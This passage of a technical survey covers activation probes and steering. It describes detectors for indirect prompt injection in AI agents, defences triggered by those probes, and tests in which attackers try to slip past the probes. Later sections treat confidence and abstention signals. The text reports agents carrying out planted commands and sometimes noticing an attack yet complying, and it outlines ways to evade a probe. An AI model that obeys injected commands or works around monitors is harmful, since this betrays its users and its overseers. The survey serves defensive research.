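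Abdelnabi and colleagues also asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise real chatbot conversations, which are full of requests that the model should leave alone. With a weak instruction to treat the conversation as data, the average distance was 1.15, about midway between clean text (0.55) and planted commands (1.57). With a forceful instruction, it was 0.54. The requests in the text hadn't changed, so the distance must also depend on how the model has been told to treat them. An ordinary support transcript could therefore set off the detector unless the prompt firmly tells the model to treat it as data. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave open what the activations capture. Wen, Wang and colleagues, in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, later built another detector on the idea that an embedded command changes the model's state.

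### Role probes and the influence of style

If role tags were clearly encoded in the activations, a retrofit could check which role the model assigns to each piece of text and quarantine any tool output that the model treats as a user's request. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes to look for this encoding.

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe. User text has user tags and also sounds like a user, so the probe could learn to recognise either the tags or the style. The researchers instead took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different sets of tags: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant, and tool. Because the words were identical under every set, the probe could distinguish the classes only by the tags' effect on the activations. For each token, the finished probe outputs five probabilities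 that add up to 1.

The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, written with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before it answers. The probes gave the model's reasoning an average reasoning probability of 85% with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In the last case, the user probability was only 2%.

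A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Messages written by users had an average user probability of 84 to nearly 100% inside user tags. It was still 76 to 88% inside tool tags, and the tool probability never exceeded 20%. Changing the tag moved the user probability by only 3 to 12 points. The system probability fell steadily with distance from the start of the prompt, and inserting system tags further along did not raise it.

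A text's style therefore affects any measurement of its authority. A high user probability may mean only that the text sounds like a user, and whoever writes a web page controls its style. For the same reason, researchers who train a probe on system-user conflicts need to balance the wording between the two sides.

Ye and colleagues' measurements don't establish their further conclusion that the model's internal representations contain no boundary between roles. In the earlier formality example, a probe learned to cancel out sentence length because length varied in its training data. Web passages rarely sound like a model reasoning to itself, so the role probe had few examples from which to learn to cancel out that style. A probe trained on text in every style under every tag might find a direction that follows the tag alone, though the model might not use that direction.

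The contaminated signal still predicts behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% in the group where the planted command had the lowest user probability and 70% in the group where it had the highest. This is a correlation, but it suggests the probes measure something related to obedience.

The researchers ask whether a detector could flag text that the software knows came from a tool but the probe classifies as a user's. In their own data, this would cause false alarms, because the probe classified users' messages inside tool tags as user text even though they were not planted commands. An agent that reads forwarded emails or chat logs would often encounter such harmless mismatches.

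### A probe for exposure, and models that notice but act anyway

The detectors so far were mostly tested on single prompts, but an agent works over many turns and may encounter a planted command on any of them. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated jobs in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Just before each of the agent's turns, a linear probe scores the activation at the end of the prompt. The label records whether the latest tool result contains a planted command, regardless of what the agent does next.

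The researchers trained the probes on 8 combinations of job type, attack wording and system prompt, and tested them on 16 in which all three were new. Across eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, compared with averages of 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. The probe scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose each model's best layer. Model size made little difference, since the smallest model reached 0.979 and the largest 0.977.

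Two further results suggest that the probe works much like a text classifier, mostly detecting a property of the text rather than a state of the particular agent. The signal was already readable in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B before their training as assistants, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. When Qwen3-8B processed transcripts from the other models, its probe did about as well as those models' own probes. Developers could therefore use a small open model to screen the input of a closed model whose activations they can't access.

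A simpler method came close on some models. The researchers put a two-option question at the start of the model's reasoning and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. For seven of the eight models, the best question they tried had an AUROC between 0.837 and 0.947. The top score came from asking Qwen3-8B whether a tool output contained a directive about how it should respond.

A model may recognise an attack and still not resist it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read a planted command and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the model named the risk in its reasoning but took no defensive action, a result that Gupta and Tembey (2026) highlight in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. In another 30.9%, its reasoning did not mention the risk. The 47.0% figure should not be applied to newer models, because Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025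 and unusually easy to attack. In the main AgentDojo runs, it carried out the planted command in 24.1% of the cases where it encountered one, compared with 1.5% for Kimi-K3 and 0.4% for GLM-5.2.

Predicting whether the model would obey an embedded command was also harder than detecting the command. On Qwen3-8B, probes trained to detect exposure to an attack had held-out AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, while probes trained to predict whether the attack succeeded had 0.825 to 0.891.

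### Five detectors on the same attacks

These detectors use different data and labels, so their published scores can't be compared directly. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, adapted five of them to one test. For each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. All the prompts had the same layout: a one-line system message, a task such as summarising a document, and the outside text. A third model labelled each response by whether it materially followed the planted command. Qwen's responses did so for 800 of the attacks and Gemma's for 569.

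The five detectors were:

- PIShield, a logistic regression on the activation of the prompt's last token, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- J-lens, an Anthropic method that translates activations into words the model may be about to use. The adapted detector is a probe on how strongly words such as "injection" and "fraud" appear. It partly relies on the start of the response, so it can't block an answer before the model begins writing.
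- The exposure probe of Dong and colleagues, retrained on AgentDojo for these two models.
- The role probe of Ye and colleagues, which here gives the average system probability of the outside text.
- Attention Tracker, which uses attention weights instead of the residual stream.

Attention blocks consist of several heads, each of which computes how much weight a token gives to every earlier token. If A(task) and A(outside) are the total weights that the prompt's last token gives to the trusted task and to the outside text, Attention Tracker's score is

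1 − A(task) / (A(task) + A(outside))

with the fraction averaged over a few selected heads. A higher score means that attention has moved from the task to the outside text. Gupta and Tembey selected 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma, using just 30 normal sentences and 30 simple injections.

The table gives AUROCs against the harmless prompts for all attacks, and separately for those the model obeyed and those it didn't.

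| Detector | Qwen, all | Obeyed | Not obeyed | Gemma, all | Obeyed | Not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

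On both models, PIShield and J-lens did better on failed attacks, and the other three did better on successful ones. PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same overall score on Qwen, but PIShield is poor at detecting successful attacks and Attention Tracker is excellent at it. On Gemma, PIShield has the highest overall score, but Attention Tracker and the exposure probe are both better at detecting successful attacks.

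This is probably because blatant commands are easy both to detect and to refuse. The attacks that succeed tend to look less like attacks, so a detector that checks only whether a command is present works worst on the attacks the developer most needs to catch. Attention Tracker measures how far the outside text has displaced the user's task just before the model answers, which is closer to measuring whether the model will obey the command.

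How the attacks were chosen could explain some of the split. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded, all written to the same pattern. These make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector that reacted to their shared wording would appear to detect obedience. They make up only 7% on Qwen, where the same split appears, so the shared wording can't be the main explanation.

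The exposure probe doesn't fully fit the pattern. Like PIShield, it uses labels for whether an injection is present and reads the end of the prompt, yet it favours successful attacks. The difference may come from the training data, because PIShield was trained on pairs of clean and injected prompts and the exposure probe on AgentDojo transcripts. The overall scores of 0.836 and 0.683 are far below the 0.934 or more that such probes reached on AgentDojo. The earlier Qwen3-8B probe had scored 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks without retraining, so the drop probably comes from the change from agent transcripts to single prompts. A test has to hold out a whole type of data to reveal a drop like this.

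The comparison also never scores successful attacks against failed ones, a test that matters for detecting obedience. It scores each group only against harmless prompts. BASIS, a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues that Gupta and Tembey cite, tests both. Its presence detector perfectly separated attacks from harmless prompts on six models, but among the attacks alone, the same score predicted which would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on success reached 0.953. Obedience can therefore be predicted before the model answers, but the designer has to collect labels that depend on the particular model's behaviour. Attention Tracker doesn't need those labels, but it needs attention weights that fast implementations of attention don't return, so the model has to run with a slower one.

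### Using the detector to trigger a defence

A detector protects an agent only if it triggers a response. In Dong and colleagues' system, when the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected commands, and it does the same for the next three turns. It does not directly edit the model's weights or activations.

They compared this with a warning in the system prompt, a reminder attached to every tool result, and the same reasoning passage inserted at every turn. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of attacks that succeeded on some of AgentDojo's hardest settings, and the second is the percentage of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

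| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 / 65.6 | 43.2 / 93.8 | 44.0 / 70.6 | 34.6 / 92.4 | 6.9 / 91.4 |
| System-prompt warning | 38.8 / 72.2 | 31.2 / 92.8 | 26.3 / 65.9 | 3.4 / 92.4 | 0.0 / 92.4 |
| Reminder on tool results | 18.2 / 68.0 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 93.5 |
| Passage at every turn | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 91.1 |
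| Passage when the probe fires | 2.9 / 69.1 | 3.0 / 88.2 | 7.0 / 66.8 | 0.0 / 89.7 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

Most of the protection comes from the passage, and the gate reduces how much the passage interferes with ordinary tasks. On Qwen3-8B, inserting the passage at every turn cut task completion by 11 points, while the gated version caused no measurable loss. Each completion figure comes from 291 runs, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

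The gate's advantage over plain-text defences shrinks on the stronger models. For Qwen3.5-27B, a reminder on each tool result was about as good as the probe, and for Gemma-4-31B a sentence in the system prompt was enough. The three smaller models in the table gained much more from the gate. The comparison doesn't include a gate driven by an ordinary text classifier, which would show whether the defence needs activations.

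The researchers also tried two ways of getting past the probe. First, they adapted attacks until they succeeded against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B. The probes still detected these attacks, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992, but the attacks had been selected for making the model obey, not for lowering the probe's score. Second, they added a sentence to the tool result telling the model not to encode its awareness of the attack. The AUROC was 1.000 on Qwen3-8B and 0.956 on Gemma-4-31B. Neither test optimised an attack directly against the probe, as a determined attacker would try to do.

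## Certainty: reading it and using it to make a model abstain

A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, so developers want a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Models often state high confidence whether or not their answers are good, so the simplest way to find those cases, asking the model how confident it is, is unreliable.

Suppose a doctor asks a model one question about a dosage and one about a rare disease, 50 times each. The model gives 95% confidence every time, but gets the dosage right 47 times and the disease right only 20 times. A rule that withholds answers below 80% confidence would let all 100 answers through. Now suppose a probe on the model's activations gives 0.92 for the dosage question and 0.45 for the disease question. The activations then contain information about correctness that is missing from the model's stated confidence. Applying the same rule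 to the probe's scores would withhold the 50 disease answers, 30 of which are wrong.

### Truth probes and negated statements

Early work looked for signals of whether a statement is true, regardless of who wrote it. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes, when trained on statements without negation, generalised poorly to statements containing "not".

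A probe that detects association instead of truth would fail in this way. "Paris" goes with "France" in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. To prevent this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites. The association then appears equally often in true and false statements, so using it doesn't improve the probe's accuracy. This works for correlates the designer has thought of, but others may remain.

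A truth probe also has the wrong target for abstention, which requires predicting whether the model's own answer to a question will be right, preferably before the model gives it.

### Predicting whether the model will be right

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) randomly sampled 50 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the share that were correct. They then used linear regression to train a probe that predicts this share from the activation of the prompt's last token. At layer 21, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with that share. On held-out questions, such probes explained at most 55% of the variance.

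A probe could achieve some of this by recognising hard questions, much as a priority probe can score well by detecting the topic of a conflict. Miao and Ungar don't compare their probe with a classifier given only the text.

They also trained a probe to predict the number the model gives when asked only how confident it is that it can solve the problem. This probe explained up to 85% of the variance, and its weights were almost at right angles to those of the correctness probe, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. As in the earlier formality example, the angle alone is weak evidence that the two signals are separate. A better test was to erase ten directions that carry information about correctness, after which the probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power. When they instead erased ten directions for stated confidence, the correctness probe kept 72 to 96% of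 its explanatory power. The model's stated confidence therefore seems to depend mostly on something other than the correctness signal.

The confidence and accuracy signals conflicted when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each signal's direction as a difference of class means. The cosine between the two directions was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but as low as −0.63 with the combined prompt. The researchers suggest that reasoning about the problem contaminates the rating. However, the combined prompt asks for the rating first, so the model gives it before any written reasoning, and the request for a solution would have to cause the change by itself.

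### Making stated confidence match the probe

Miao and Ungar built a steering vector to change the confidence that the model states. They used 11 versions of the rating prompt, most of which told the model to be more or less cautious. For each question, they took the average activation when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over many questions to get the vector. Topic and difficulty largely cancel out because each difference comes from a single question.

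The full system then works as follows:

1. The probe predicts the share of right answers for a new question. A correction curve, fitted on separate validation questions, removes any consistent over- or underestimate.
2. On the validation questions, the researchers try steering strengths α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and record the model's average stated confidence at each one.
3. They use this relationship in reverse to choose α for the new question. If the probe predicts 40%, and α = −0.6 gave an average stated confidence of 40%, the question gets α = −0.6.
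4. The model rates its confidence 50 times with this steering applied, and the system reports the average. The model solves the problem in a separate pass without steering.

The table gives calibration error, in points, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. SteerConf is a rival method that combines the ratings the model gives under more and less cautious prompts.

| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered to match the probe |
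|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

A system could also get a low calibration error by giving the model's average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on individual questions is harder to reduce that way. On Qwen, this gap fell from 36.9 to 11.8 points.

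These are large improvements, but all the information about correctness comes from the probe. A developer could display the probe's corrected prediction next to the answer and skip the steering and the 50 ratings. The comparison leaves out this option, so it doesn't show that steering adds anything. Steering would be more useful if it also made the wording of the answer suitably cautious, but in this experiment it only changes a separate rating.

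The steering vector also worked better on some models than on others. A vector built from MATH raised Llama's average stated confidence on MMLU from 18.7% to 76.2%, but Qwen's only from 64.0% to 68.8%. Miao and Ungar did not test whether the corrected confidence scores improve abstention.

### Models with little signal beyond output confidence

A correctness probe is worth attaching only if it finds errors that simpler measures miss. One such measure is output confidence, the probability a model assigns to its most likely next token. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) tested how much probes add to it. Carmichael trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each next token of Wikipedia text, then controlled for output confidence and the length of the activation vector. On the smallest GPT-2, this reduced the rank correlation between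 the probe's score and the model's loss from 0.55 to 0.28. Across 13 models, the controls removed 58% of the raw signal on average.

The remaining correlation was 0.263 in Qwen2.5 3B but only 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B. Carmichael's best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same way. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while six with other shapes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the three scored 0.297 early in training, then lost most of the signal even as it kept getting better at predicting text. Probes with a hidden layer didn't raise these models' scores to the level of the others.

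Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width but scored 0.313 and 0.093, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe matters too. A developer would therefore have to measure the signal in each model.

Correctness probes can still work on a model with a low score. Miao and Ungar's system worked well on Llama-3.1-8B, which has one of the lowest scores here. Their probe predicts the accuracy of whole answers, and they did not control for output confidence. On such a model, a probe may predict errors well but add little information beyond output confidence.

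Carmichael also applied the Wikipedia-trained probes, without retraining, to reading comprehension, medical exam questions and TruthfulQA on three models. The probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of the questions. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors were flagged only by the probe. In the other two, the shares were 6.6% and 4.1%.

Much of this could be chance, since any two methods that flag different cases will each catch errors that the other misses. On GPT-2's next-token predictions, the probe alone caught 14.4% of errors, while random flagging would have caught 13.0%. The probes also failed on confident wrong answers to TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57. These answers are often common misconceptions that the model has learned as fact, so its activations may contain no sign of the error.

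*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) starts from words for doubt and certainty, so it needs no correctness labels. The researchers sort the words into four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. They then run the J-lens, which translates activations into words, in reverse to get a direction for each word at a chosen layer. For each kind of uncertainty, they subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction, then make the four results orthogonal. At the end of the model's reasoning, they measure how well the activation aligns with these directions and multiply the result by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

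Braun and colleagues report that this score outperformed established measures on three reasoning models and transferred to new data more reliably than estimators trained on correctness labels. It still outperformed them when they controlled for output length, an important check because wrong answers tend to be longer and a score can look good just by measuring length. Adding the directions to the activations also made models hesitate on simple questions. This shows that the directions affect behaviour, but a retrofit that makes a model hesitate on questions it can answer would be harmful.

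### Steering Gemma 3 towards and away from abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether certainty can control abstention. The test used obscure factual questions with four possible answers and added "5" as an option for abstaining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

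To build a steering vector for Gemma 3 27B, the researchers calculated a margin for each question:

m = C(best answer) − C(abstain)

C is the probability the model gives to an option, corrected for calibration. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so that the vector would not simply contrast right answers with wrong ones. From the 75 questions with the highest margins and the 75 with the lowest, they chose 25 from each group, balanced so that no answer number was much more common than the others. The vector is the average activation at the last token of the prompt for the high-margin group, minus the same average for the low-margin group. They scaled it to 3% of the usual length of the activations, multiplied it by a strength between −2 and 2, and added it at a single layer while the model answered 500 other questions.

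Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, both averaged over layers 30 to 40. The table converts the reported rates into numbers per 100 questions.

| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
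| Towards low confidence | 66.5 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 59.2% |
| Towards high confidence | 7.0 | 49.9 | 43.1 | 53.7% |

The model gave 59.5 fewer answers per 100 questions in the low-confidence condition than in the high-confidence condition, losing about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones. Withholding the same number at random from the high-confidence condition would have removed about 32 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Steering therefore greatly changed how often the model abstained, but it was barely better than random selection at making the model abstain on questions it would have answered wrongly.

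This isn't surprising, because the method adds the same vector for every question, which makes the model more or less willing to answer in general but gives it no new information about which answers are wrong. There was also little such information to use. In a version of the task without the abstention option, the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the answer probabilities.

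The experiment shows that this direction affects abstention, because changing the activations changed the model's choices on questions that weren't used to build the vector. It's less clear whether the direction represents confidence in the answer. The margin used to select examples includes the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group, so the vector may partly represent a preference for option 5.

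Kumaran and colleagues try to settle this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the best answer, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But the model always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when option 5 (abstaining) is more probable than the best answer. The intermediate variable is therefore almost the same as the outcome, and any vector that made the model abstain less often would give a similar result.

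The researchers also used the prompt to control abstention, telling models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. With GPT-4o, higher thresholds led to more abstention and higher accuracy on the remaining answers, but the model's behaviour did not closely match the stated thresholds. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half of the time at a threshold of only 46%. The original wording had little effect on Gemma 3, and the team had to generate 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well. A prompt takes less work than a steering vector, but developers would have to test the wording on each model.

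Even with the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o wasn't very good at choosing which questions to abstain on. It abstained on 56.6% of them, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it still answered. Since it could answer 63.7% of the questions correctly, perfect selection would have let it answer the same number as it did (43.4%) without any errors.

### Is it confidence or willingness to commit?

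A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), separated the confidence rating from the decision to abstain. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then sees its own answer and decides whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Across eight models and four sets of questions, the rating predicted this decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average difference of 0.16 in AUROC.

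This gap could be an artefact. If a model abstained whenever its rating was below 70%, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, even if it were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the answer's token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. This test relies on the assumption that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about correctness, which is reasonable for these models but doubtful for models that reason at length before answering.

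Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. Just after the model had answered, and before it had seen the prompt about abstaining, a probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66 at the same position. The two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01.

Kumaran then built two steering vectors from differences of class means, one between answers the model rated high and low, and the other between answers with high and low token probabilities. The vectors partly overlapped, with a cosine between 0.35 and 0.48 at layers 31 to 40. To isolate what was specific to the ratings, Kumaran subtracted the part of the rating vector that lay along the token-probability vector. Steering along the remainder towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps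 because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along the part of the token-probability vector that did not overlap with the rating vector also changed how often the model abstained.

So at least two separate directions affect abstention, and one of them comes from ratings that predict correctness only weakly. A developer who steers along a "confidence" direction may only change how readily the model sticks with its answers. The subtraction isn't conclusive, though, because two directions at right angles can still affect the same computations in later layers. Kumaran also tested it on only one model. In Gemma 3 27B, the two vectors overlapped too much to separate (cosine about 0.80).

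The steering experiment measured how often the model abstained, which doesn't show whether the additional abstentions replaced wrong answers. Without steering, the models abstained modestly more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The difference ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points in the four models without written reasoning.

### Boosting uncertainty features on known errors

Another approach changes a few features instead of adding one direction. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tried this on Qwen3-4B with short logic stories. For example, if a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one, the model should say it doesn't know whether the pencil is in the blue box. There were 300 such stories and 150 with a definite answer.

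The model wrongly gave a definite answer in 27% of the uncertain stories when the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. When it could choose its own verb, such as "is" or "might be", the error rate was 14%. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of the uncertain stories.

The researchers took their features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reproduces the output of a feed-forward block using few active features. They looked for features that were more active in the uncertain stories and that also made "might" or "could" more likely as the next word. On stories the model had got right, suppressing the top 20 of these features reduced the share of correctly uncertain answers from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. The researchers conclude that the model gives a definite answer by default and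 that a small set of features overrides this when the evidence is incomplete.

Tripling the activity of the 20 uncertainty features made the model switch to "I don't know" on 30 of the 82 stories where it should have given that answer but hadn't. This raised abstention accuracy on the 300 uncertain stories from 72.7% to 82.7%. The features came from an experiment on verbs, so this result shows that they carry over to a different way of expressing uncertainty. Boosting them barely affected numerical ratings, correcting only 1 of 241 errors.

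This accuracy could not have gone down, because the researchers boosted the features only where the model was already wrong. A deployed system has no labels showing which answers are wrong. If it did, it could replace each wrong answer with "I don't know" and get all 300 uncertain stories right without boosting any features.

A real system would have to boost the features on every question or use a detector to choose when to boost them. Boosting them on every story would also affect the 150 with a definite answer, nearly all of which the model got right. If this turned more than 30 of those correct answers into abstentions, it would introduce more errors than the 30 it corrected. Mazzaccara and colleagues do not report boosting the features on every story, but another of their experiments suggests that the boost can affect answers that need no hedging. On questions about everyday actions,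 it weakened some answers about likely events as well as unlikely ones. For example, the model's answer to whether someone could start a fire using kindling changed from "can" to "could".

A detector might avoid such side effects, but only if it could identify the model's errors. Gemma 4's correctness probe has an AUROC of 0.66, so it would often flag the wrong cases. Detecting one specific cause of error, such as invented names in the question, is easier but misses other errors.

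## Adapters trained to report certainty or correct a decision

A correctness probe can do badly because the activations contain little information about errors, as may be the case in Gemma 4, or because a weighted sum can't extract the information they do contain. An adapter can help with the second problem. It modifies the layers below the probe, which changes the activations the probe reads. The probe stays linear, and training adjusts the two together. The adapted layers can combine information that the original model kept apart, or preserve information that it would have lost before the probe's layer.

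A high score from a trained adapter is hard to interpret because the adapter may have learned from the labels to compute a signal that the original model didn't have. The model also uses the activations the adapter changes to write its answers, so leaving the adapter on during writing can change the behaviour it was meant to monitor.

### Training a model to grade answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared a frozen model with an adapted one. They used LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, which are now old models. They collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, marked each as right or wrong, and trained three graders that predict the mark from the question and the answer:

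- Probe: a small neural network on the frozen model's last-layer activations.
- LoRA: the same network, plus a rank-8 adapter in the model.
- LoRA with a prompt: an adapted model that is asked whether the answer is correct and chooses between "no" and "yes".

The frozen probe beat simple prompting on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, good results required an adapter. The adapter with a prompt also transferred better between formats. After training only on multiple-choice questions, it graded open-ended answers better than a probe trained on open-ended questions.

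To test whether the graders only recognised hard questions, the researchers trained another adapter with the original marks but replaced every answer with a wrong one, so that only the question could help it predict the mark. This adapter did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than the adapter trained on the real answers. Much of the frozen probe's accuracy could therefore come from the question alone, while the adapter trained on the real answers had also learned to check them.

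The method did not seem to rely on information about errors that only the answering model has. Mistral 7B graded LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Classifiers built on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which have no access to the answering model, also roughly matched the frozen probe. A developer could therefore use an adapted open model to grade a closed model's answers. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

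Training also penalized the adapter for changing the model's predictions of the answer's tokens. Averaged over six models, this penalty made the adapter's percentages much more reliable, reducing calibration error from 29.9 to 10.8 points. It only slightly improved how well the adapter ranked answers, raising AUROC from 0.702 to 0.716.

Kapoor and colleagues used the original weights to answer and the adapted weights to grade, so the adapter couldn't make the answers worse. But an ordinary LoRA changes the model's activations for every token, so the adapted model has to process the whole conversation again before grading the answer. IBM's activated LoRA avoids this by applying the adapter only to tokens after a trigger sequence. In IBM's certainty adapter for its Granite models, the trigger follows the finished answer, and the adapted model then generates a certainty rating. The model can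 reuse the activations it already computed for the question and answer, but the adapter can change only how later tokens use those activations.

### Detecting invented names during writing

A single grade is of limited use for a long answer that mixes true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained detectors that score every token as the model writes it, to flag invented entities such as names, dates and citations.

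To produce the labels, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in thousands of long answers, and the researchers counted an entity as invented if the model couldn't confirm it. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test, the labelling system found 729 of 904 planted errors, but it also rejected 15.8% of the correct entities it checked.

The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The adapted version also has a LoRA in every layer below it. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the mistake may be in only one, such as the last digits of a year. The table gives AUROCs and compares both detectors with the best of three uncertainty measures: the entropy of the next token, how improbable the chosen token was, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly.

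| Model and test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, long factual answers | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
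| Llama-3.3-70B, trivia | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long answers, the linear probe accounts for most of the improvement over the uncertainty measures, and the LoRA adds about 0.04. The LoRA matters more for trivia and mathematics on the 8B model, where the linear probe is slightly worse than the best uncertainty measure. The detectors were not trained on mathematics, so their results there show that the signal isn't limited to invented names. However, linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than those trained on long answers.

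If the 70B model writes a text with 200 entities, 40 of them invented, both detectors would wrongly flag 16 of the 160 real entities at a false positive rate of 10%. The linear probe would catch about 26 of the invented ones, and the LoRA version about 29. These rates depend on imperfect labels. The same system labelled the training and test data, so a detector can score higher by reproducing that system's mistakes.

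The figures in the table come from text generated by the original model. In use, the LoRA would be active while the model generates text, and could change it. Obeso and colleagues therefore tested a penalty on the divergence between the adapted and original models' next-token probabilities. With a medium penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.890, so most of the benefit remained. The divergence was close to zero, MMLU accuracy was unaffected, and GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers 52.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

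Without a penalty, the adapter changed the model's output substantially. Some lightly penalised versions seemed to admit uncertainty more often instead of inventing facts, although this is only an informal observation. Users might welcome that change, but the adapter wasn't trained to produce it, and a developer who wanted only a detector would have to re-evaluate the model.

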